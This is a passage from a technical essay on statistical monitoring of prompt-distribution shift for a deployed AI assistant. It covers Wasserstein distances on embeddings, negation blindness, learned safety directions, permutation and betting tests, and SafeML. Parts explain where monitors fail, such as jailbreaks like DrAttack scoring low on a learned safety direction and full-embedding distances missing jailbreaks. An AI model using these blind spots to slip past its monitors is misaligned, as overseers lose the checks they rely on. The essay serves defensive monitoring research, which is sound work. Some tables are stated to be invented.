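Other measurements of intrinsic dimension are similar. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) reports about 10 to 30 for 300-dimensional word vectors. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) finds 4 to 32 for machine-written variations of medical texts in 768 dimensions, with higher values at higher temperatures. The table gives the results of the same sphere calculation for lower-dimensional surfaces.

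| Dimension of the sphere's surface | Data needed to halve the error | Average distance to the nearest of 3,000 vectors | Rise in the estimate when every vector moves by 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 times | 0.54 | 0.0045 |
| 20 | 1 million times | 0.79 | 0.0031 |
| 40 | 1 trillion times | 0.98 | 0.0025 |
| 81 | 2 × 10^24 times | 1.11 | 0.0022 |
| 767 (the full sphere in 768 dimensions) | about 10^231 times | 1.32 | 0.0019 |

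The correction helps, but not enough, because even at 10 dimensions the null distance is at least 0.54, nearly eight times the radius of 0.07. Reducing the null distance to 0.07 would take about two trillion prompts per sample.

These dimensions are rough, and Wikipedia is not user traffic. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) warns that estimates depend on the encoder and that the common estimators rest on different assumptions. The developer can get a figure for its own prompts from null distances at two sample sizes, a method due to Block, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Wasserstein Distances*:

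dimension ≈ log 2 / (log of the null distance at n − log of the null distance at 2n)

If the null distance is 0.84 with 750 prompts per sample and 0.81 with 1,500, the formula gives a dimension of 19. If the second distance were 0.82, it would give 29, so the developer should average over many random splits. In a test on images of handwritten sevens, Block and colleagues found that even 2,048 images were too few for the formula to work well with straight-line distances. It worked better with distances measured along the data's own surface, approximated with a graph of near neighbours. Noise that pushes points off the surface also inflates the estimate.

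### Uneven directions

Embeddings also vary more in some directions than in others, a property called anisotropy. Tsukagoshi and Sasano measured it with IsoScore, which is near 1 when the vectors vary equally in all directions and near 0 when most of the variation is in a few directions. The encoder gte-Qwen2 scored 0.005 with classification prompts. Smaller encoders scored higher, and E5-small scored 0.44.

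Uneven variation lowers the null distance, because the samples differ by chance mainly along a few directions. Encoders can also crowd all texts into a narrow cone, but this doesn't help the developer, because the null distance, the real shifts and the certified radius all shrink in proportion. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, shows this crowding in the E5 family of encoders, which give cosine similarities of 0.6 or more even to sentence pairs that people rated as very dissimilar. Such pairs are at most 0.89 apart, and if risk jumps from 0 to 1 within that distance, as with the refusal paraphrases, the certified radius can be no more than about 0.003.

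### Opposite meanings, nearby vectors

Cao tested whether encoders separate a sentence from its negation. The test used a benchmark of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and a program negated the first sentence of each pair by adding or removing a "not". Among the pairs rated least similar, the encoders placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to its unrelated partner in 99.27% of cases. Among pairs that people judged roughly equivalent, the negation was still closer about half the time. The partner was usually closer only among near-paraphrases, in 77% of cases.

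In one of Cao's examples, an encoder gives two headlines about polar bears and obesity a similarity of 0.82, although they mean nearly the same thing. It gives the first headline and its negation a similarity of 0.94. The corresponding distances between unit vectors are 0.60 and 0.35. Negation can affect the embedding even less in longer texts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) takes a long sentence about grant funding and changes "may be available" to "may very well be available", which yields a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raises it to 0.98.

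According to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), the problem arises because encoders learn to represent words by their contexts, and a statement and its denial appear in much the same contexts.

Neither experiment used harmful requests, but suppose 10% of users switch from asking how to prevent an accident to asking how to cause one, and each prompt's embedding moves by 0.35. This adds at most 0.035 to W1. If another 10% switch to a harmless new topic 1 unit away, they can add 0.10, almost three times as much. If the first switch also takes the assistant from never causing harm to always causing it, L is at least 2.9 and the certified radius is at most 0.0012.

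A new language can raise W1 just as a new topic can. An influx of Portuguese speakers raises it even if they ask the same questions as everyone else, unless the encoder gives translations identical vectors.

*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) shows that length also matters for replies. The experiment averaged the embeddings of safe replies and scored other replies by their similarity to this average. It compared safe and unsafe replies to the same prompts to hold the topic fixed, using two human-labeled collections and four encoders. The score ranked a safe reply above an unsafe one between 46% and 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Ranking by length alone gave 53% on one collection and 60% on the other.

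Yet the same vectors contained information about safety. When Kadadekar scored replies along the line from the average unsafe reply to the average safe one, the ranking was right 59% to 74% of the time. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) also finds that, in encoders that match texts to images, adding "not" moves a text's vector by 31% of its length in a fairly consistent direction, but the usual similarity score captures this shift poorly. An ordinary distance gives every direction the same weight, so large differences in topic outweigh small differences in intent.

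### Directions learned for safety

One remedy is to find the direction that matters and measure W1 only along it. *CG-Probes* (Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues, 2026) covers the first step, finding the direction, for a cancer centre that wanted to recognise urgent messages from patients.

1. They took real search queries with low urgency and had a language model rewrite each as a more urgent query on the same topic, with similar length and tone.
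2. They subtracted the embedding of the original from that of the rewritten query. The shared topic largely cancels out.
3. They averaged these differences over about 400 urgent queries to obtain one direction. The projection of a new query onto it is the query's urgency score.

Řeháček and colleagues compared the scores with oncologists' grades, using an agreement measure where 1 is perfect. The scores reached 0.65 for medical urgency and 0.81 for psychological urgency, while agreement between two oncologists was 0.78 and 0.96. A third scale, for sensitive topics, had no pairs with matching topics. Its direction mostly separated clinical from administrative questions, and topic accounted for 81% of the variance in its scores, compared with 12% and 22% for the two urgency scales.

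The statistical problem nearly disappears along a single direction. If the prompts' scores along it have a standard deviation of 0.1, the distance between two samples of 3,000 from the same distribution is about 0.003. A shift of 0.07 in those scores produces a measured distance of about 0.07.

The projected W1 doesn't measure shifts in any other direction, so, like the sliced distance, it can't confirm that inputs are within the radius. It could do so only if the chance of harm depended only on the score. In *Reflex-Guard*, DrAttack prompts get low scores, which shows how an attack can break that assumption.

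Learning the direction also takes unsafe examples. Kadadekar needed between 80 and 634 labelled unsafe replies to recover most of the ranking. Replacing them with an unlabelled mixture of replies worked much worse when only 5% of the mixture was unsafe. The hypothetical developer has 12 harmful replies in 3,000, or 0.4%, so it would have to collect more by red-teaming. Řeháček and colleagues also had too few examples in their logs, with only two queries at the highest level of psychological urgency, so they generated the rest.

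### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It keeps the directions along which the embeddings vary most and discards the others. Cutting dimensions loses little on tasks that sort texts into broad classes. Tsukagoshi and Sasano kept only the first 8 dimensions of vectors from two large encoders, and performance on classification tasks, including recognising toxic comments, barely fell. Performance on search and fine-grained similarity fell more. Other ways of reducing dimensions, including PCA, showed the same general pattern.

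Moderately reducing the number of coordinates is not enough for W1. If the intrinsic dimension is already 20, going from 768 coordinates to 32 barely changes the null distance. With 3,000 vectors on a unit sphere, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.03 if the sphere's surface has two dimensions, 0.10 if it has three and 0.19 if it has four. Of these, only the two-dimensional surface allows a null distance below 0.07. *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures* (2025) accordingly uses two principal components to check whether 1,000 text embeddings look Gaussian, and describes the full-dimensional W2 as statistically difficult.

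Tests that only detect whether something has changed are less sensitive to this choice. In *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023), reducing the dimension made little difference to two such tests with two of the three text representations.

The main risk with PCA is that it keeps the directions in which embeddings vary most, and these may not be the directions that indicate danger. For example, the odd string from the forum might change the embedding only along a direction that PCA discards.

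### A shift without a shift

Too many dimensions can also cause methods that don't use transport distance to fail. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) studied a common way to adapt a classifier after a drift alarm. The classifier outputs a set of plausible labels, calibrated so that the set contains the true label 90% of the time. After a shift, the method recalibrates by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs. The weight is the density ratio, which is how much more likely an input is under the new distribution than under the old. Leong estimated it by training a logistic regression to tell old embeddings from new ones.

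For three of four safety classifiers, the regression perfectly separated old inputs from new ones. It classified all 300 calibration examples as completely unlike the new inputs, so each received the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no reweighting, and the software raised no error.

In a control experiment, Leong randomly split embeddings from a single source into groups of 300 and 200, so there was no shift between them. In 768 dimensions, the regression still separated the groups with 94% accuracy on its training data. On new data, its ranking score was 0.53, barely above chance (0.5). The high training accuracy is expected because a flat boundary can split 500 points in general position in 768 dimensions into any two groups.

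Reducing the embeddings to 32 principal components made the weights informative again. On a collection of public jailbreaks, the share of label sets that contained the true label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for the classifier Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The collapse returned for ShieldGemma at 64 components and for both classifiers at 128. Leong measured this recovery only for a shift from all-harmless calibration examples to all-harmful new ones, so the gain does not come from correcting covariate shift alone.

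Thirty-two dimensions are enough here because a linear classifier has only 33 parameters. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, W1 is a maximum over all 1-Lipschitz functions, a far larger family, so it picks up chance differences in far fewer dimensions. The max-sliced distance, which searches over directions as Leong's regression does, needs separate data for the same reason. Tran, Bai and colleagues (2024) write in *Understanding Learning with Sliced-Wasserstein Requires Rethinking Informative Slices* that finding the best direction is generally intractable.

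### Random slices

The ordinary sliced distance avoids overfitting because it chooses its directions without looking at the data. Most of them are almost at right angles to any given shift. A random unit vector in d dimensions has a component along the shift that is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√d, and the average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. A shift along one direction therefore shrinks, on average, by the factor

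√(2/π) · 1/√d = √(2/(πd))

This gives the earlier factor of 0.041 at d = 384. At d = 768 the factor is 0.029, so a shift of 0.07 contributes only 0.0020 to the sliced distance. But slicing also reduces the noise. For vectors spread evenly over the sphere, the sliced null distance with 3,000 vectors per sample is about 0.0012, which is less than the shift's contribution. In the full W1, the same shift added 0.0019 to a null distance of at least 1.32.

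Tran and colleagues explain why the shrinkage is harmless in itself. If the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace, slicing in all d dimensions gives the same result as slicing inside the subspace, multiplied by a constant. For W1 the constant is about √(k/d), or 0.16 for k = 20 and d = 768. It scales the shift and the noise equally, and the sampling error falls as n^(−1/2) regardless of dimension. With too few slices, however, the average over slices is unreliable, and Tran and colleagues note that it is often too low.

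### Smoothing and kernels

Nietert and colleagues prove that adding Gaussian noise to both distributions also restores the n^(−1/2) rate in any dimension. The noise must be strong enough to fill the gaps between sampled prompts. In 768 dimensions, a standard deviation of 0.036 per coordinate gives noise vectors of about length 1, comparable to those gaps. Their bound on how much the noise can reduce W1 is then 2.0, which is the largest possible W1 between distributions of unit vectors, so the bound can't rule out a large original distance even when the distance after adding noise is small.

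The fast rate can also come with enormous constants. The proof for W2 includes a factor of exp(1/(4σ²)) for centred vectors of length 1, which is about 10^83 at this noise level. As the noise grows without limit, the smoothed distance approaches the distance between the two means. It then misses any change that leaves the average embedding unchanged, such as an increase in both very cautious and very aggressive prompts.

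Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average similarities under a kernel, also has a small sampling error. But checking whether inputs fall within the certified radius requires an upper bound on W1. *Controlling Wasserstein Distances by Kernel Norms with Application to Compressive Statistical Learning* (Vayer and Gribonval, 2021) shows that, for the usual kernels, MMD gives such a bound only if the distributions satisfy additional conditions. If a developer can't verify those conditions for prompt embeddings, a small MMD is reassuring but doesn't prove that the deployed model's inputs are within the certified radius.

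### Testing the distance on a known shift

Before relying on any of these distances, the developer can test whether they respond to the changes that matter.

1. Measure the null distance between random halves of the evaluation set, as before, but over 50 splits. The spread of the results shows how much it varies by chance.
2. Replace 5% of one half with jailbreaks that played no part in training the encoder or choosing a direction, and compute the distance again.
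3. Replace 5% with harmless prompts on a new topic instead.
4. Express each rise over the null distance as a multiple of the spread.

The following results are invented.

| Change to one half | W1 on full embeddings | W1 along a learned safety direction |
|---|---|---|
| None (average and spread over 50 splits) | 0.812 ± 0.002 | 0.005 ± 0.002 |
| 5% jailbreaks | 0.814 | 0.014 |
| 5% recipes | 0.824 | 0.005 |

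On full embeddings, the recipes raise the distance by six times the spread, while the jailbreaks raise it by only one times the spread. A test based on this distance would flag the recipes and miss the jailbreaks. Distance measured along the learned direction responds to the jailbreaks but not to the recipes.

*A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) applies the same logic to published data. It uses a Wasserstein distance to compare how true and invented answers are spread out, then shuffles the labels 100 times to estimate the distance expected by chance. For the model gemma2-9B, the distance with the original labels exceeded this baseline on 81% of prompts.

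The test shift should be just large enough to use up the margin. If jailbreaks succeed half the time, they use up the margin of 0.0035 when they make up 0.7% of traffic. In the invented example, 5% jailbreaks move the average score by roughly 0.0125, so 0.7% would move it by less than 0.002, below the null distance of 0.005. Larger samples help when the distance is measured along a single direction, because the error then falls as n^(−1/2). With 150,000 prompts per sample, the null distance would be about 0.0005. The developer doesn't have to grade replies to all these prompts, because measuring the distance requires only the prompts. It can store a large ungraded sample of the traffic from which it drew the 3,000 evaluation prompts and use that as the reference.

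## Setting the alarm threshold

After choosing a representation and an estimator, a developer has to decide which values of W1 raise an alarm. This takes two thresholds, one for a change test and one for a radius check. The change test shows whether the inputs differ from the evaluation set by more than chance would explain. The radius check shows whether they have moved beyond the certified radius, within which the 1% limit provably holds. The threshold for the change test falls as the samples grow, but the certified radius doesn't depend on how many prompts the monitor collects.

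In the role-play example, W1 is twice the difference between role-play's share of the window and its share of the evaluation set. If role-play makes up 11.5% of a window of 10,000 prompts and 10% of the evaluation set, the measured W1 is 0.030.

### Testing for any change

The permutation test finds out how large a distance chance alone would produce.

1. Compute W1 between the evaluation set and the window.
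2. Pool all 13,000 prompts, shuffle them, and deal them into one group of 3,000 and one of 10,000. Compute W1 between the groups.
3. Repeat step 2, for example 999 times.
4. Count the shuffles whose distance is at least as large as the real one. Add 1 to this count and to the number of shuffles, and divide. The result is the p-value.
5. Raise an alarm if the p-value is at or below the chosen false-alarm rate, such as 5%.

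If the input distribution has not changed, the labels "evaluation" and "window" are arbitrary, and the real distance is no more likely to be the largest than any shuffled one. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5% for any representation. The upward bias of the plug-in estimate does not raise this rate, because it affects the real and shuffled distances alike. In the example, about 2% of shuffles give a distance of 0.030 or more, so the test raises an alarm.

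When the window has shifted, the pool mixes old and new prompts, and the shuffles show how that mixture varies. In *Partial Wasserstein and Maximum Mean Discrepancy distances*, Viehmann (2021) instead draws both groups from reference data. The developer can do this once, before monitoring starts, and reuse the threshold for every window. This method takes 13,000 reference prompts in this case, but they don't need grades.

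A developer with only the 3,000 evaluation prompts can set the threshold by splitting them at random into halves many times and taking the 95th percentile of the distances between halves. *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) sets its threshold similarly, by holding out a fifth of the data at a time. Five folds give only five distances, too few to locate a 95th percentile, so the developer should use hundreds of random splits. Using smaller samples also raises the threshold, from 0.026 for the full samples to about 0.043 for halves of 1,500, so a distance of 0.030 would no longer raise an alarm.

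The power of a test is the chance that it raises an alarm after a shift of a given size. The table shows roughly what the permutation test can detect in the role-play example at a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power.

| Prompts in the window | Smallest detectable W1 | Role-play share at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.064 | 13.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 11.8% |
| Unlimited | 0.032 | 11.6% |

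Beyond 10,000 prompts, a longer window barely helps, because the remaining noise comes from the evaluation set.

Caron and colleagues describe the test's limiting behaviour when the tester knows the reference distribution exactly. For a window of m prompts, the power tends to 1 if √m · W1 grows without bound, and is no better than the false-alarm rate if √m · W1 shrinks to zero. Any fixed shift, however small, therefore becomes statistically significant with enough data. For example, if the role-play share rises from 10% to 10.1%, the harm rate rises from 0.400% to 0.403%, which is too small to matter in practice. With about 1.4 million prompts in each sample, the test would detect this shift four times out of five. Viehmann reports p-values as low as 10^−10 in practical applications where a person looking at the data would see no relevant drift.

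### Comparing the distance with the radius

The radius check needs a confidence interval for W1 and has three possible results:

- If the upper limit is below the radius, the certification stands.
- If the lower limit is above the radius, the guarantee is lost.
- If the radius lies between the two limits, the check is undecided.

With L = 0.0144 and 97.5% confidence for the harm rate, the radius in the role-play example is 0.21. The developer can double the textbook interval for a difference between two shares.

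| Role-play share in a window of 10,000 | Measured W1 | Interval for W1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 0.03 | 0.005 to 0.055 | Certification stands |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.17 to 0.23 | Undecided |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.27 to 0.33 | Guarantee lost |

The change test raises an alarm in all three rows. A developer who relied on it alone would suspend a valid certification at 11.5%.

More data can settle the undecided case, but enlarging the window alone is not enough. Even with an unlimited window, the upper limit would be 0.22, because the 3,000 evaluation prompts give only a rough estimate of the original role-play share. With 150,000 ungraded reference prompts and a window of the same size, the interval would narrow to 0.195–0.205, and the certification would stand.

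On full embeddings, where the null distance alone can exceed 1, the check is nearly always undecided.

### SafeML and its buffer

Engineers monitoring classifiers in vehicles and computer networks faced the threshold problem before developers of language models did. In *SafeML*, Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) proposed storing the distribution of each input feature for each class during training. In operation, the monitor collects unlabelled inputs in a buffer, groups them by predicted class, and compares each group with that class's stored distributions. It can use the Wasserstein distance or one of several related measures, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves.

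The monitor has three levels of operation. If the estimated accuracy is high, the system runs normally. If there are too few inputs for an estimate, the monitor keeps filling the buffer. If the estimated accuracy is low, a human or another controller takes over, as when a self-driving car prompts the driver to take the wheel.

The accuracy estimates were good for strong classifiers and poor for a weak one. On XOR, a small artificial dataset whose classes no straight line can separate, the Wasserstein-based estimate for a nearest-neighbour classifier was within 2 percentage points of its lowest true accuracy. For a linear classifier, the estimate was 75.5%, but the lowest true accuracy was 50.8%, about the same as guessing. With an alarm threshold of 70%, the linear classifier would have stayed in service.

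Aslansefat and colleagues gave no rule for choosing the buffer size or the threshold. The SafeML project's documentation still gives no universally safe value for either and leaves the choice to experts on each application.

In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) tried to choose the threshold systematically. Using the CARLA driving simulator, they trained classifiers to recognise whether a simulated driver was safe, moderate or dangerous.

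1. They measured the difference between training and test data as an effect size, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. A power analysis then gave the number of samples needed to detect a difference of that size. The highest number for any driver profile was 91. They multiplied it by a safety factor of 1.3 and settled on 120, which is four seconds of driving at 30 frames a second.
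2. They computed the distance from misclassified test points to the training data and used it as the initial threshold. For the nearest-neighbour model, the Wasserstein distance was about 4.5 times as large for misclassified points as for correctly classified ones.
3. They raised the threshold in steps of 0.1 standard deviations and counted true and false alarms at each step.

For moderate drivers, this procedure gave a usable threshold with most of the distances. For dangerous drivers, the ratio of true to false alarms was far worse, which makes the monitor a weak safeguard. The test was also easy, because Farhad and colleagues counted a batch as wrong only if the model misclassified all 120 frames, and as right if it classified at least 96 correctly. They counted the batches in between as neither, although those are the hard ones for a threshold.

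The figure of 120 is probably too low as well, because a standard power analysis assumes independent samples and consecutive frames look much alike. With a correlation of only 0.1 between frames, 120 of them carry about as much information as 9 independent ones.

For the assistant, the effect size should be the smallest shift that matters, not the difference between two existing datasets. In the role-play example, that shift equals the radius, 0.21, and a test on about 100 independent prompts detects a shift of this size with power above 80%.

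Later work uses the alarm but does not solve the threshold problem. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) feeds it into a Bayesian network, a model that combines uncertain evidence, along with speed, spacing and sensor quality for a simulated convoy of self-driving vehicles. An alarm about a traffic-sign image raises the probability of a critical classifier failure from about 4% to between 42% and 54%, which sends the vehicle into a fallback mode. This is a sensible way to treat an uncertain alarm, since other evidence can still affect the outcome.

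However, their alarm is questionable. They compare the colour values of a single image with those of all training images of the predicted class and raise an alarm if the p-value for any of the three colour channels is 0.01 or less. One image usually has a narrower range of brightness than a whole class of images, so a tiny p-value may be weak evidence that the image is unusual. They report some misses, as well as false alarms on correctly classified signs. *Q-SafeML* (Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos, 2025), which adapts the method to quantum computers, still lists threshold tuning as a challenge.

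### Cycles and heavy users

A threshold set from random splits accounts for sampling noise but not for other harmless variation in real traffic, such as daily and weekly cycles and bursts of user interest. Leong set thresholds for safety classifiers from 50 simulated unshifted streams, aiming for a false-alarm rate of about 3%. On 200 unshifted streams per classifier, the actual rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%. Mixed production traffic multiplied the false-alarm rate by 5.4 unless Leong recalibrated the threshold on representative traffic.

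The developer can take null distances from past traffic by comparing Saturdays with earlier Saturdays. These distances suit only the change test, because if ordinary weekend traffic lies outside the certified radius, the certification doesn't cover it, even though it recurs every week.

Heavy users cause a different error when the test shuffles single prompts. Suppose one user's script sends 300 role-play prompts, and the other 9,700 prompts in the window have the usual share of 10%. The window's share is then 12.7% and W1 is 0.054. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 shuffles would produce so large a distance, because shuffling single prompts scatters the 300 over both groups. Shuffling users instead keeps each user's prompts together, so the script's prompts all land in the same group and a distance of 0.054 is not unusual. The 300 prompts still count in full in the radius check, since the harm rate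 is an average over prompts, but the confidence interval has to treat users as the independent units, which makes it wider.

### Windows that cover part of the certified range

An evaluation set collected over a year contains tax questions, exam questions and holiday plans, while a window from one week in April may contain mostly tax questions. W1 is then large although every prompt in the window has close relatives in the evaluation set. Viehmann's remedy is the partial Wasserstein distance, which matches the window to only a fraction α of the evaluation set:

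W1^α = (1/α) · min Σ T_ij · d_ij

Each of the m recent prompts must receive exactly α/m of mass, and each of the n evaluation prompts can supply at most 1/n. The remaining evaluation mass stays unmatched. With α = 1, this is the ordinary W1. With a single recent prompt and α = 1/n, it is the distance to the nearest evaluation prompt, a common way to detect outliers. The 1/n cap matters when recent inputs repeat. If a camera freezes and sends the same picture 50 times, the copies can't all match the nearest evaluation picture, so the distance rises.

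Viehmann compared drift tests on photographs in ten classes, using 1,000 reference images and windows of 50. Some windows contained all ten classes and others only one. Blurred images simulated drift. The ordinary Wasserstein distance raised many false alarms on one-class windows without blur. The partial distance raised far fewer on these windows but detected weak blur poorly. A partial version of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses weights from the partial transport plan, was more reliable.

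The partial distance is risky for a certification, because the certified limit is an average over the whole evaluation distribution. If a window consists entirely of role-play prompts, its partial distance at α = 10% is zero, since the evaluation set has enough role-play prompts to match them all. Yet the harm rate in that window is 3%, three times the limit. A valid bound has to allow for the possibility that the matched fraction contains all the harm:

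rate(Q) ≤ rate(P)/α + L · W1^α

With an upper bound of 0.65% and α = 0.1, the first term alone is 6.5%, well above the 1% allowed in total. The developer can use the partial distance for the radius check only if α is above 0.65. At α = 0.8, the first term is 0.81%, which leaves 0.19 percentage points for movement. Separate bounds for each component of the traffic usually work better.

### Checking again and again

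A false-alarm rate of 5% applies to a single check. If the developer checks every hour and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%. Viehmann notes that even a rate of 1% is unworkable for a monitor that runs several hundred tests a day. Stricter rates need more shuffles, since 999 shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.001. Viehmann avoids the extra shuffles by fitting a smooth curve, a shifted gamma distribution, to the shuffled distances and estimating small p-values from its tail.

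Sequential tests solve the problem by treating monitoring as a betting game. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new input before seeing it. The game is fair as long as the distribution of inputs hasn't changed. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The developer can therefore check after every prompt and raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

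The difficulty is to make the game fair when the developer knows the old distribution only from a sample. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, solve it exactly for a single score per input. The n reference scores divide the line into n + 1 gaps, and each new score falls into one of them. If nothing has changed, the chance that input number t falls into gap j is

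(1 + number of earlier inputs in gap j) / (n + t)

Gaps that already contain many scores are probably wide, so the next score is more likely to fall in one of them. The bettor wins by predicting which gap the next score will fall in better than this formula does. In a test on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 50 reference images were enough to reach an 80% detection rate after 20 corrupted images.

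Kuang and Xia also prove a limit on detection that holds however long monitoring continues. If the scores are normally distributed and their mean shifts by 0.03 standard deviations, then with 3,000 reference prompts, any test that keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% for every possible distribution has at most about a 50% chance of ever detecting the shift. Their test assumes independent inputs, so heavy users can still cause false alarms.

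These bets can win on any change, so over a long period the wealth may grow because of a trivial one. The developer can adapt the game to the certified radius with Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. If W1 is within the radius, the mean in deployment of any function φ with Lipschitz constant 1 exceeds its mean in evaluation by at most the radius. If the game pays the value of φ on each new prompt and charges the evaluation mean plus the radius, the bettor therefore cannot expect to profit while W1 is within the radius.

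In the role-play example, φ can be 2 for role-play prompts and 0 for others. The test subtracts 0.43 from each value, made up of 0.20 for the evaluation mean, 0.02 for its sampling error and 0.21 for the radius. With a bet of 0.5, each role-play prompt multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.5 × 1.57 = 1.785, and each other prompt multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.43 = 0.785. Setting the alarm at a wealth of 40 limits the false-alarm rate from betting to 2.5%, and the allowance for sampling error adds another 2.5%. If the role-play share jumps to 40%, the wealth reaches 40 after about 43 prompts. At a share of 25%, just outside the radius, it takes about 1,000 prompts even with the best bet.

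A long period without a shift weakens such a test. At the usual share of 10%, the wealth shrinks by about 15% per prompt, so after a few hundred prompts the bettor has almost nothing left to bet when a shift arrives. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, address this in tests against a fixed reference set by spreading the wealth over many possible starting times. They prove that their method detects a late shift quickly, and it still limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

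Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, add a fresh unit of wealth at every step:

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) · (1 + λ_t · r_t)

Here M_t is the total wealth after input t, λ_t is the size of the bet, and r_t is the payoff minus the charge. With the added money, raising an alarm when wealth reaches A now guarantees that, on average, at least A inputs pass before a false alarm. For a service with 10,000 prompts a day, A = 300,000 gives an average of at least a month. In the role-play example, a jump to 40% would still raise an alarm within about 150 prompts.

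The bettor may also change φ as the data come in, for example by asking a language model which concepts seem to have become more common. The choice must depend only on earlier inputs, not on the reference set. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, Zhou and colleagues detected shifts faster with adaptive bets than with fixed ones at the same false-alarm level. Their guarantee is exact only in the limit of an infinitely large reference set, but 30 reference examples were enough to control false alarms in their experiments.

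Betting in this way can show that the guarantee is lost, but not that it still holds. To show that it still holds, the developer needs an upper limit on W1 that remains valid every time they check the data. Confidence sequences provide such limits, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each check, that all simultaneously contain the true value with a stated probability. These intervals are somewhat wider than ordinary ones. In the role-play example, the developer can compute a confidence sequence for the role-play share and apply the three-way rule after every prompt.

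If replies are graded, the developer can test the harm rate directly. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) describes earlier sequential tests by Podkopaev and Ramdas that check whether a model's risk has crossed a preset threshold. Such a test needs no embedding or value for L, and it also covers conditional shift, but each step requires a graded reply.

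## How other drift detectors compare

W1 is one of many statistics suitable for the change test, and some of the others are faster and more sensitive on high-dimensional embeddings. The radius check requires a distance in the same units as L. The alternatives in this section can sometimes show that the inputs have left the certified radius, but they cannot confirm that they are still inside it.

### MMD and energy distance

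By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, W1 is the largest difference between the means of any function with Lipschitz constant 1. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) has the same form, with a smaller family of smooth functions:

MMD(P, Q) = sup over f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1 of [mean of f under P − mean of f under Q]

The family and the norm ‖f‖ come from a kernel k(x, y), a formula for the similarity of two inputs. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²), where the bandwidth γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Computing W1 requires an optimisation, but MMD has a closed formula:

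MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 · E k(X, Y)

X and X′ are independent draws from P, Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q, and E is the average. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, which means that MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. MMD is then a true metric, as *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) notes. The standard estimate of MMD² in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) averages the kernel over all pairs of prompts, except each prompt paired with itself. If the input distribution hasn't changed, this estimate is zero on average, so there is no null distance to subtract.

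In the same notation, the energy distance, which came up earlier with Sinkhorn's algorithm, is

ED(P, Q) = 2 · E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

If P and Q are the same, two prompts from different samples are on average as far apart as two prompts from the same sample, and the terms cancel.

### Why dimension drops out of the error

Both quantities are averages of a fixed formula over pairs of inputs, so their sampling error falls as n^(−1/2) in any dimension if the formula's values are bounded. The plug-in estimate of W1 instead depends on how close each prompt is to the nearest prompts in the other sample, and in high dimension even those are far away.

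For the energy distance the null value has an exact formula. Colasanto, Focardi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Rates of MMD Empirical Estimation with Power Kernels*, give a version equivalent to

average ED between two samples of sizes n and m = (1/n + 1/m) · E‖X − X′‖

The simple estimate is biased because it includes the zero distance from each prompt to itself, which makes the within-sample averages slightly too low. Dimension affects this bias only through the average distance between two prompts, which is at most about 1.41 for unit-length vectors.

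In the earlier calculation with 3,000 vectors per sample on the unit sphere in 768 dimensions, the W1 estimate was at least 1.32 with no shift, and moving every vector by 0.07 raised it by 0.0019. The energy distance is 0.0009 with no shift, and the same move raises it by 0.0035.

### From transport plans to plain averages

In the result of Ramdas and colleagues described earlier, putting more weight on entropy gradually turns the average distance that mass moves under the optimal plan into E‖X − Y‖, the average distance between independent draws from the two distributions. The energy distance is built on this average, so it doesn't require a search for the plan that moves mass the least. This makes it stable, because no plan is fitted to random variation in a particular sample, but it also means that the energy distance no longer measures how far mass must travel.

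A second step leads from energy distance to MMD. Every kernel has a matching dissimilarity:

d(x, y) = ½ · [k(x, x) + k(y, y)] − k(x, y)

The energy distance computed with this d equals the squared MMD. For the Gaussian kernel, d is 1 − exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²), which levels off at 1 for points much more than γ apart, so moving such points even farther apart barely changes the MMD.

### What the values mean

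The table compares the three distances for the role-play shift, which moves 30% of the mass by 2 units, and for a shift that moves the same mass by 20 units.

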